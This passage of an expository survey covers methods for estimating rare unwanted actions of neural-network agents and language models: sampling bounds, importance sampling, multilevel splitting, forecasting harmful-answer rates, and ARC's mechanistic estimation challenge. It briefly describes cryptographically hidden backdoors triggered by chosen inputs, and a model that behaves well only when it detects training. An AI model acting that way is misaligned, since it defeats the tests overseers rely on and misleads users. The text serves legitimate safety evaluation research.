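The violation rate is an action probability only if every input is equally likely, which is rarely true of a real sensor. Weighting each input by how often it occurs doesn't make the exact calculation easier in general, because equal weights are a special case of the weighted problem. Marzari and colleagues also assume that inputs come in discrete steps, which is true of any digital sensor.

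Action probabilities are harder to compute when the agent has memory. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) consider agents whose networks carry an internal memory from one step to the next. They fix the current observation and ask what share of the agent's possible memories would lead to an unwanted action. Calculating this share exactly is #P-hard, so they aim for an estimate within a chosen margin of error at a chosen level of confidence.

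This estimate is misleading if the memories are drawn uniformly at random, because most combinations of numbers that the memory could hold never arise from anything the agent experiences. Marzari and Marchesini instead run the agent and train a classifier to recognise the memories that its history can produce. The share of these memories that lead to a mistake still isn't quite the probability of a mistake, since some of them occur much more often than others.

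The problem can be hard even with a single input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows this for ReLU networks with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four nodes in each layer. Determining whether the output of such a network ever exceeds a given limit is as hard as determining whether a formula has a satisfying input, because one number can encode many bits in its digits and a network with enough layers can process them one after another. The heating controller is therefore simple because of its code, not because its sensor supplies only one number.

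Networks without ReLU or a similar function can be much easier to analyse. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that if every node just outputs its weighted sum, checking whether any allowed input leads to a given kind of output is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve quickly. But this assumes that the predictor knows the weights exactly, and they might vary on faulty or analogue hardware. Wurm proves that if each weight may vary even within a very small range, determining whether some variation could produce a given kind of output is at least as hard as any problem in NP, even for these simple networks.

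These hardness results all concern the worst case, so they show that some networks are hard to analyse without showing that any particular one is. Wurm notes that a problem can be complete for a hard class and still have easy instances. Wurm also reports a different, cryptographic limit from work by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues. Under standard assumptions, someone can hide behaviour in a network so that no efficient algorithm can find it by examining the weights. Inputs that trigger such behaviour must be too rare for random sampling to find, so a forecast for ordinary inputs can still be accurate. But the forecast can fail if someone who knows the trigger chooses what the agent observes.

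## How much can be learnt by running the code on sampled observations?

A predictor who can't calculate the probability of an action can still estimate it by running the program on randomly drawn inputs, which is called sampling or Monte Carlo estimation. If the program has a memory or uses random numbers, the predictor has to draw the memory's contents and those numbers at random too.

Hoeffding's bound gives a number of runs that is always enough. Suppose the true probability is p and the action occurs in a share p̂ of n independent runs. Then for any error e:

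P(|p̂ − p| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability d gives:

n = ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For an error of 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, n is 3.69 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 runs. An error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. The size of the program doesn't appear in the formula, so a one-line controller and a language model need the same number of runs, although each run of the language model takes far more compute.

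The bound is conservative because it has to hold for every p. For an error of three percentage points, it gives about 2,050 runs. The figure in the last section was a thousand, about half as many, because it came from approximating the errors by a bell curve. Both figures assume independent runs. If a thermometer's bias changes from day to day but stays the same within each day, we learn little more about that bias from a thousand readings on one day than from a single reading.

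### Actions that never occur in the test

An error of 0.01 is too large to be useful for an action with a probability of one in a million. Hoeffding's formula would require 1.8 trillion runs to estimate that probability with an error of one in a million. A much tighter bound is available if the action never occurs during testing. The chance that an action with probability p is absent from all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after n runs without the action, the 95 per cent upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. This limit is about 1 per cent after 300 runs and one in a million after three million. If the action occurs once, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

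Three million runs is a large test, but a widely used system can handle far more than that in a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, say that deployed language models receive billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure with a rate of one in a million would happen about a thousand times a day. Showing that a failure happens less than once a day would take three billion clean runs, equal to three days of the system's entire traffic.

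If an agent makes random choices, a few runs can miss a rare failure even when the input never changes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues had five models answer each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times, sampling their words at random. When Llama 3.1 8B took the most probable token at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. Over 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant model, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B in small samples, but to more after about a thousand answers per request.

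### Importance sampling

A tester can save runs by making a rare event common on purpose and then correcting for having done so. This is importance sampling.

Take the heating controller in a room at 23 degrees, with a thermometer whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree. It switches on with probability 0.00135. By ordinary sampling, an estimate with a standard error of a tenth of that figure takes about 74,000 runs. Suppose the tester instead draws readings from a bell curve centred on 20 degrees, so that half the runs switch the heating on. Each of those runs now counts for much less than one event. Its weight is:

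w(o) = p(o) / q(o)

Here p(o) is the probability of the reading in the real room and q(o) is its probability in the test. A reading of 20 degrees is about 90 times as common in the test as in the room, so its weight is 0.011. A reading of 19 degrees has a weight of 0.00055. The tester adds up the weights of the runs that switched on and divides by the total number of runs. This estimate is right on average, and about 340 runs give the same precision as 74,000 ordinary ones.

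The test distribution must be able to produce every input that causes the event. When the loose wire sometimes makes the thermometer read zero, the true probability of the event is 0.011. But a bell curve centred on 20 degrees almost never produces a zero, so the tester's estimate stays near 0.00135, and nothing in the results would suggest that it is wrong.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a series of commoner ones. For the same controller, the tester might proceed like this:

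1. Draw 1,000 readings from the real distribution. About 159 are below 22 degrees.
2. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 again.
3. Move each copy by small random steps that follow the thermometer's error distribution, rejecting any step that goes back above 22 degrees. The copies then spread out over the readings below 22.
4. Count how many are now below 21 degrees, which is about 143, and repeat the copying and moving with 21 as the limit.
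5. Count how many are below 20 degrees, which is about 59.

The estimate is the product of the three shares, 0.159 × 0.143 × 0.059, or about 0.0013. In the adaptive version, the tester sets each level during the test so that a fixed share of the copies survives.

Splitting needs a score that shows how close a run came to the event. The temperature reading can be the score for the controller, but a mailbox sensor that reports only "mail" or "no mail" gives no intermediate values. A score can also mislead. For the robot that acts only if its bits satisfy a formula, the obvious score is the number of conditions satisfied, but an input that satisfies 399 of 400 conditions may be very different from the one that satisfies them all.

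### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested such methods on three language models small enough to check, with one, two and four layers. Each model always output its most probable next token. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a given token on random strings drawn from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, English words, Spanish text and fragments of Python code.

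To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. For each model and distribution, they then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

Two of the four methods compared use importance sampling. One treats each input position separately and makes tokens more common if they tend to raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs on which the target scores highly, so it can find combinations of tokens that jointly raise the score.

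The other two methods run the model on ordinary random inputs and extrapolate, so they don't need the model to produce the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other records the model's last activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output), splits each set into two parts, and recombines parts from different runs. This turns 65,000 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the estimate is right only if the two parts vary independently.

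Both importance-sampling methods did better on average than recombination, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Changing tokens separately worked best on the one-layer model, while the random walk worked best on the four-layer model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Even the random walk was typically off by a factor of about five on the four-layer model, compared with about 14 for the constant guess.

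These results depend on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, their loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returns because none of the inputs it samples produces the target. So before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities.

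Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in real use. Their loss stays finite for an estimate of zero without any adjustment, and the user can choose how much more heavily it penalises underestimates than overestimates. They also apply multilevel splitting to the model's activations instead of its input. Their method fits a distribution to 65,536 recorded sets of activations, starts with 2,000 of them, and moves them towards values that would produce the target token. About 40 per cent survive each level, so reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels.

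The table gives average losses on the four-layer model. Lower is better, and only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Wu and Hilton's loss, after adjustment | Parulekar and Liu's loss, errors in both directions cost about the same | Parulekar and Liu's loss, underestimates cost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.62 | – | – |
| Bell curve | 2.48 | – | – |
| Recombined activations | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
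| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Splitting on activations | – | 28 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling drops from first to last, mainly because its estimates of zero now count in full. Splitting on activations is best when overestimates and underestimates are about equally bad, though on the two-layer model it only ties with recombination. When underestimates are worse, recombination is best on all three models because it tends to overestimate. A tester worried about a catastrophe may prefer a method that overestimates, but one who has to investigate every alarm may not.

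The new method's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. A token with a probability of one in a billion came up only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, so the estimate used as its true probability has a standard error of about 48 per cent. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens that occurred least often, splitting no longer beat recombination on every model, although it kept its lead when they gave extra weight to the rarest remaining tokens. Splitting is also slow, taking about 408 seconds per token on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for recombination and one to two minutes for importance sampling.

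Estimates from splitting on activations also depend on the shape of the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu tried 12 hard target tokens with hexadecimal inputs. When they fitted a bell curve to the activations, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. With their usual distribution, which makes extreme values more likely, only one was.

### Whole answers

A single token from a four-layer network is very different from the behaviour of a deployed system. Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers from models with 1 billion to about 14 billion parameters. They keep the input fixed, and the randomness comes from the model's choice of words.

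They make an unsafe version of the model by taking its average activations on unsafe examples, subtracting its average activations on safe ones, and adding the difference to its activations as it writes. This makes harmful answers more likely. They sample answers from the unsafe version and use a second model to classify each one as harmful or not. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. To stop a few huge weights from dominating the average, they blend the two versions or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

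The estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the weights, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the estimates. Some of the published estimates, such as one of five in a trillion, are far smaller than the checks could confirm. If none of 10,000 answers from the original model shows the behaviour, that only establishes that the rate is below about three in 10,000.

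### Forecasts from smaller tests

Jones and colleagues instead start from the probability that a particular query produces a bad answer. This probability varies widely between queries, and much of the risk comes from the few queries where it is highest. A larger deployment will include queries with higher probabilities than any in the test, so they forecast how the highest probability will rise with the number of queries.

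Their method measures the probability for every test query, takes the ten highest, and assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of queries. For example, suppose the worst query in a hundred succeeds with probability 0.0001 and the worst in a thousand with probability 0.01. The tenfold increase in queries has halved the natural logarithm, from −9.2 to −4.6. If that continues, the worst query in 10,000 will succeed with probability 0.1 and the worst in 100,000 with probability 0.32. A test of a thousand queries could therefore be used to predict a query that works about one time in three, even if every answer in the test was harmless.

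They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the right answer 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the queries.

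Most of these figures are for the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, 75 per cent of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 100,000 queries to a billion would extend the same line by another four powers of ten, and there are no data to show that it stays straight.

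### What the runs cost

Agents that use tools and take many steps cost much more to run than a model that gives one answer. In *AgentAssay* (2026), Bhardwaj considers how a developer can check whether a change to an agent has lowered its success rate by ten percentage points. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 10 per cent chance of missing a real drop, this takes about 100 runs per scenario. That figure is about right if the old rate is known to be 90 per cent, but an agent that used to succeed half the time would need about 210 runs.

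A suite of 50 scenarios then takes 5,000 runs. Bhardwaj assumes, for illustration, that a complex agent costs $5 to $15 a run, so a single check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj's own experiments, on three fairly simple scenarios, took 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about 3 cents a run. The table applies both prices to the sample sizes above.

| Aim | Runs | At 3 cents a run | At $5 to $15 a run |
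|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a ten-point drop in one scenario | 100 | $3 | $500 to $1,500 |
| Estimate a rate to within one point | 18,400 | $550 | $92,000 to $276,000 |
| Rule out a rate above one in a million | 3 million, all clean | $90,000 | $15 million to $45 million |

Sequential testing needs fewer runs than a test whose length is fixed in advance. After each run, the tester compares how well the results so far fit "no drop" and "a ten-point drop", and stops once one fits much better than the other. Bhardwaj reports that this saved 78 per cent of the runs, though this is a developer's result for their own tool. Sequential testing helps most when the answer is clear, but the 3/n rule still applies.

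Bhardwaj also proposes checking recordings of earlier runs, which requires no new runs. This works for finding out what the agent did, such as whether it broke a rule. It is less informative about a changed agent, because that agent may act differently at the second step and then receive observations that aren't in any of the recordings.

### Which inputs the estimate covers

Every estimate in this section depends on both the program and the distribution of inputs it is run on. A tester who runs the heating controller only in rooms at 23 degrees will correctly report that it almost never switches on, but however many times they run it there, they won't learn that it switches on 31 per cent of the time at 20.5 degrees.

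A change in the inputs has a limited effect if no input becomes much more common. Suppose that every input is at most k times as probable in use as it was in the test. Then:

P(action in use) ≤ k × P(action in the test)

If the rate in the test is below one in a million and k is 1,000, the rate in use is below one in a thousand. But if users send even one kind of input that the test could never have produced, k is infinite and the test provides no guarantee about that kind of input.

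Small changes of wording can greatly change how a language model behaves. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst rewording. A test with one wording per request would have missed this variation, however many answers it sampled.

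Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, which is sensible for ordinary users. It works less well for attackers, who change their queries in response to the model, or for people who put a new model to uses that its predecessor couldn't handle. The program can change too. Bhardwaj describes a hypothetical support agent whose share of correctly routed requests falls from 93 to 71 per cent after the language model's supplier updates it without announcing it.

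The agent may respond to differences between testing and use. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training. They raise this as a reason to estimate very small probabilities, but their experiments don't test whether any model does it. Such a model could pass any number of ordinary test runs, because the inputs that trigger its bad behaviour wouldn't appear in them.

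They suggest testing on a distribution that gives every possible real input at least a tiny probability. This makes k finite but enormous. If some real inputs are a billion times rarer in the test than in use, guaranteeing a rate below one in a thousand in use requires a rate below one in a trillion in the test. Ordinary sampling would need three trillion clean runs to show that.

Importance sampling could reduce the number of runs, but only if it can find inputs that cause the bad behaviour, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with a 256-bit output. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output. But that output's probability is easy to estimate. The function scrambles its input so thoroughly that every output should be about equally likely, which gives a probability of about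 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

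## Can a network's behaviour be estimated from its weights without running it?

The estimate for SHA-256 in the last section came from an argument about how the function works, not from running it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, is looking for a general way to do the same for neural networks. Given a network's weights and a description of its input distribution, an algorithm would deduce the network's average output without drawing random inputs. ARC calls this mechanistic estimation. If the output is 1 when an agent takes some action and 0 when it doesn't, the average output is the probability that the agent takes that action.

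ARC wants these estimates mainly for failures too rare for sampling to find. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a training scheme in which a second program, a catastrophe detector, classifies each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. The developers look for input distributions that make catastrophes more likely, and at the same time train the model to make them less likely. Both steps require the probability of a catastrophe.

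### Three one-in-a-million conditions

Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability that it reports a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating this by treating the system as a black box would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each condition's probability from about a million runs and multiply the results, using about three million runs in all.

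Three million runs is a bare minimum. With a million runs per condition, there is about a 75 per cent chance that at least one condition never occurs, which makes the estimated product zero. Ten times as many runs would almost always avoid this, and the saving would still be enormous.

The estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If the same unusual inputs trigger all three, the true probability is one in a million and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. A weaker dependence between the conditions might raise the probability to one in a billion, and three million runs would probably show no sign of it. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from the network's structure.

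ARC imagines an explanation of this structure in a formal language that an algorithm could use to calculate the estimate. The explanation might be as long as the network itself and just as hard for a person to follow, and ARC doesn't expect people to find the structure by reading the weights. Most other research on interpreting neural networks aims for a partial understanding that people can share.

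### Passing a distribution through the layers

A mechanistic estimate can start from a summary of the input distribution and calculate how each layer changes that summary. In the networks ARC has studied most, each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero.

The simplest method, mean propagation, follows the mean of each unit and a rough measure of spread. Weighted sums are easy, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. ReLU is harder, because the mean of its output depends on the whole distribution of its input. The method assumes that this input follows a bell curve, which is usually about right when it is the sum of many small contributions. If the input z has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

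E[ReLU(z)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. For a standard normal z, the mean after ReLU is 0.399, and a similar formula gives a variance of 0.341.

A network with two hidden units shows what this leaves out. Its input x is standard normal, and its output is:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The second term is zero when x is positive, and the first is zero when x is negative, so y equals x in both cases. The output therefore has a variance of 1 and exceeds 1 with probability 0.16.

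Following the two units separately gives the right mean, 0.399 − 0.399 = 0. But if the predictor treats them as independent, it adds their variances to get only 0.68 and estimates the chance that y exceeds 1 as 0.11. One unit is always zero when the other is positive, so their product is always zero. Their covariance is therefore 0 − 0.399², or −0.159, and the variance of the difference is 0.341 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.159 = 1.

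Covariance propagation tracks the covariance of every pair of units as well as the means. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) save time by keeping only the first term of the formula for how ReLU changes the covariance of two different units. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network of this kind.) The shortcut causes little error in a wide random network, where the inputs of any two units are only weakly correlated. In the small example, the units' inputs are exact opposites, so the shortcut overcorrects.

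| Method | Variance of y | Chance that y exceeds 1 | Chance that y exceeds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units treated as independent | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.00014 |
| Covariance by the shortcut | 1.18 | 0.18 | 0.0029 |
| Exact covariance | 1 | 0.16 | 0.00135 |

Treating the units as independent underestimates the probability of exceeding 1 by about 30 per cent, but underestimates the probability of the rare event, exceeding 3, by a factor of nearly ten.

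Even exact means and covariances can give wrong probabilities. If the network adds its two units instead of subtracting them, the output is |x|, which has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.36. A bell curve with that mean and variance gives the output a 9 per cent chance of being negative, although |x| is never negative. It also gives a 2.3 per cent chance of exceeding 2, half the true figure.

Cumulants extend the summary. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order ones measure how lopsided the distribution is, for single units and for groups of two or three. A bell curve's cumulants above the second order are all zero, so the higher ones describe how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. *Cumulant propagation*, which ARC introduced in 2022, carries all cumulants up to a chosen order from layer to layer. A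 layer of 256 units has 256 means, about 65,000 second-order cumulants and about 17 million third-order ones, although Wu and colleagues found a more compact way to store the higher orders.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that every network architecture has an estimator that can reason from a network's structure. Given a short enough explanation of a particular network, the estimator would estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in about the same time. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

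In symbols, M_θ(c, x) is the output of a network with weights θ. The input has two parts, a context c that stays fixed during each estimate and a part x that varies at random. The estimator G receives the weights, an explanation π, the context and a tolerance ε. It competes with a sampler that runs the network 1/ε² times, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs. The principle claims that for every θ there is a π that lets G meet these conditions:

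1. The explanation is at most a constant multiple of the length of the weights: |π| ≤ O(|θ|).
2. G takes at most a constant multiple of the sampler's time: O(Time(M_θ) / ε²).
3. On average over contexts, G's squared error is no larger than the sampler's:

   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

4. G is mechanistic.

For example, if an agent acts half the time in every context, its output has a variance of 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.01, G's typical error must be at most half a percentage point.

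ARC's first version of the principle had no context, which made it trivial. The explanation could contain the network's average output, and G could return it. In the repaired version, the same explanation has to work for a randomly chosen context c. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages, too many for a short explanation to list.

The principle would be trivial without the word "mechanistic", because G could ignore the explanation and draw samples, but the word has no formal definition. ARC uses it to mean roughly that G must deduce its answer from the network's structure. Suppose the explanation only indicates that the average output is 0. G then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, changing its estimate only for the 100 inputs it tried, because nothing it has deduced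 from the network's structure implies that the others behave the same way. If the output really is always 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but G can't give the right answer until it has one.

The argument for the principle is that a pattern too strong to be a coincidence must have a cause that an explanation could describe. Suppose simple reasoning about a circuit with 100 input bits gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because several parts of the circuit share inputs, an explanation can describe this. If instead only ten of the bits matter, and 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give an output of 1, there is nothing more to explain, but G can check all the combinations in less time than sampling takes.

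This makes the principle plausible but doesn't prove it. ARC reports that it has solved some special cases, including estimating what share of inputs satisfy a randomly chosen logical formula. Counting those inputs exactly is #P-complete, but the principle requires only an estimate as accurate as sampling would give.

### Wide random networks

Wu and colleagues published ARC's most detailed test of the idea in May 2026. (This is a different Wu from the one who worked on the earlier paper on rare outputs.) The test covers networks with random weights, as they have before training. Every layer has the same width, n, and the inputs are independent standard normal numbers. The estimator receives the weights of one network and estimates the average of each output.

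For a network of width n and a required error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², because each run takes about n² steps. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to only n/ε². The proof covers wide networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, when ε is small enough. ReLU isn't a polynomial, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments.

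In the main experiment, the networks had four hidden layers and a width of 256, and Wu and colleagues compared each estimate with the average of 17 billion runs. The best versions of cumulant propagation were more accurate than sampling at computing budgets across seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, they matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was about a thousandfold with two hidden layers, but the fourth-order versions did worse than sampling with eight.

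The test on rare events used a threshold in place of the last ReLU, so that the output was 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The third-order method used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs. By the 3/n rule, that many runs without the event would show only that its probability is below about one in 1,900. The mechanistic estimates had a typical error of under 30 per cent for probabilities around one in 570,000. They remained better than the alternatives for probabilities down to around one in 50 million. Below that, no method did much better than estimating zero.

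One alternative method fitted a normal distribution to samples of the value before the threshold, and most of its error came from leaving out the higher cumulants. Another estimated the third cumulant from samples, which improved accuracy, but propagating that cumulant from the weights was more accurate still.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, cumulant propagation was still faster than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but it was often slower on deeper ones. The program spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which it carries out inefficiently, and it repeats some calculations that the operation count leaves out. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this, but they haven't yet shown that it does.

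Sampling also has a stronger guarantee. Hoeffding's bound applies to every program, whereas the new theorem limits the average error over many random networks. The error for one particular network could be much larger than this average, and the method's output doesn't show when this happens.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Unlike sampling, cumulant propagation gets less accurate as networks get deeper, because each layer adds to the errors of the previous ones. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for L hidden layers and cumulants up to order K, the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K.

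In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better methods. According to AIcrowd, contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of every unit, within a limit on arithmetic operations. The main score depends on the estimates for the last layer. Programs may use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible programs to avoid sampling entirely.

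The organisers have changed the size of the networks with each round.

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Layers divided by width | Leading methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment in the May paper | 256 | 4 | 1/64 | Cumulant propagation |
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Cumulant propagation combined with small trained networks |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Mostly variations on sampling |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Open until 17 October 2026 |

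The organisers write in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best Phase 1 methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". The results at 32 layers have therefore gone against ARC's expectation so far, although that expectation was about the best possible method rather than the best one people would find in six weeks.

In *A technique census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) used a language model to help survey the methods other contestants had published. One contestant had found that ARC's third-order method was 46 times better than sampling at four layers but only 1.3 times better, and unstable, at 32 layers. The fourth-order method ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. A simpler method that tracks only means and variances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling.

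Several of the best published entries spread their inputs more evenly than random sampling would. Doubling the input of these networks doubles the output, so a formula can account for the input's length, and the program only has to average over its direction. Two contestants independently built the same fixed set of 66,048 well-spread directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), which describes one of these two entries, reports a score 4.2 times better than a reference sampler's. The score rewards using less computing power as well as accuracy, and the squared error alone was 2.7 times lower.

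That entry also shows why "mechanistic" is hard to define. ARC's rule of thumb, which it says is not entirely correct, is that a mechanistic method avoids random or pseudorandom sampling. The entry's fixed set of directions contains no random numbers, but the program still runs the network on thousands of inputs and doesn't explain the average it gets. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, for a separate prize that rewards ideas more than scores, express less interest in methods that rely heavily on sampling.

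Propagation was still useful as an aid to sampling. One entry ran each network on random inputs and also calculated the average output of the sixth layer from the weights. If the sampled average at that layer was higher than the calculated one, the program adjusted its final estimate to compensate. This improved the results by a factor of about 2.4 on networks that the contestant hadn't used for tuning. I suspect that combinations like this will be useful sooner than purely mechanistic estimates, because sampling can correct some of the errors in the theory.

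The full Phase 1 results may change this picture. According to the survey, the entries at the top of the public leaderboard had errors roughly a hundred times smaller than those of the best published entries, and nobody had explained how they worked. Some contestants worried that others had tuned their programs to the 50 public test networks. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a contestant pointed to one entry that used exactly the same amount of arithmetic on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. The organisers were still re-evaluating the entries on private networks when they opened Phase 2.

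The Phase 2 networks were made wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation. Their ratio of layers to width is the same as in the May paper's four-layer experiment, so if ARC's conjecture about depth is right, the error should be similarly small. A win for cumulant propagation in Phase 2 would therefore be only weak evidence that it can handle deep networks.

### Trained networks

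The main limit is that all these networks are untrained, so they don't do anything a predictor would want to forecast. ARC starts with them because every network begins with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan for extending the work to trained networks to a proof by induction, in which the random network is the base case and each step of training is an inductive step.

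In a wide random network, the higher cumulants are small enough to leave out, but training can make particular ones large. Suppose training has linked three units so that the number active is always even, although each is active half the time and any two are independent. An agent that acts only when all three are active will never act, because three is odd. But the units have the same means and covariances as three fully independent units, so an estimate based only on those gives a 12.5 per cent probability that the agent acts.

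ARC proposes to give the estimator "advice" about which higher cumulants to follow, and to update that advice after each training step. The advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have been drawn at random, which would amount to a compressed description of the weights. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a model might begin by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse) to its own weights. The estimator might then need a compressed description of the result instead of the weights.

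Mechanistic estimates have been used to train networks only in small experiments. Wu and colleagues trained a network 8 units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide, by reducing a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with the same amount of arithmetic, perhaps because the estimator is reliable only for random networks and the smaller network became less random as it learnt. They note that in 2022 Fischer and colleagues used a similar method, based on means and covariances, to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

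Some contestants asked for a challenge with trained networks. The organisers replied that contestants could then use a lot of computing power beforehand to fit a predictor to examples of such networks, and that mechanistic methods would struggle to beat that predictor. The organisers may still consider the idea.

The method also needs a formula for the input distribution, but someone predicting a deployed agent's behaviour usually has only examples of the messages or sensor readings the agent receives. Wu and colleagues list this as an open problem. An agent with a memory may also apply the same weights at every step, as recurrent networks do. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than the networks it has handled, because reusing the same weights makes complicated structure more likely to arise.

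A predictor who has the source code might also need access to the agent's training process. The matching sampling principle is only that a good explanation exists, so ARC has a second version in which a program monitors training and builds the explanation during it, in about the time that training takes. Wu and colleagues think that this kind of access will probably be necessary for trained networks and for networks designed to mislead the estimator. It might help with the cryptographically hidden behaviour that no efficient algorithm can find in the finished weights, because the program could record how the behaviour got there. A developer who kept such a record could then forecast an agent's actions better than an outsider who had only the weights.

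## What can be proved about an agent that acts on noisy observations over time?

An estimate of an agent's behaviour, whether from sampling or from the weights, can be badly wrong with no sign of the error. A proof is reliable as long as its assumptions are true. A worst-case guarantee is a proof that the agent's action is acceptable for every observation within a stated range. A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that a bad outcome has at most a stated probability under a stated model of the noise.

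If the heating controller's thermometer is never wrong by more than half a degree, we can guarantee that the heating stays off in a room at 21 degrees, even in the worst case. If the errors follow a bell curve, any reading is possible, so we can give only a probabilistic guarantee.

### Interval bounds

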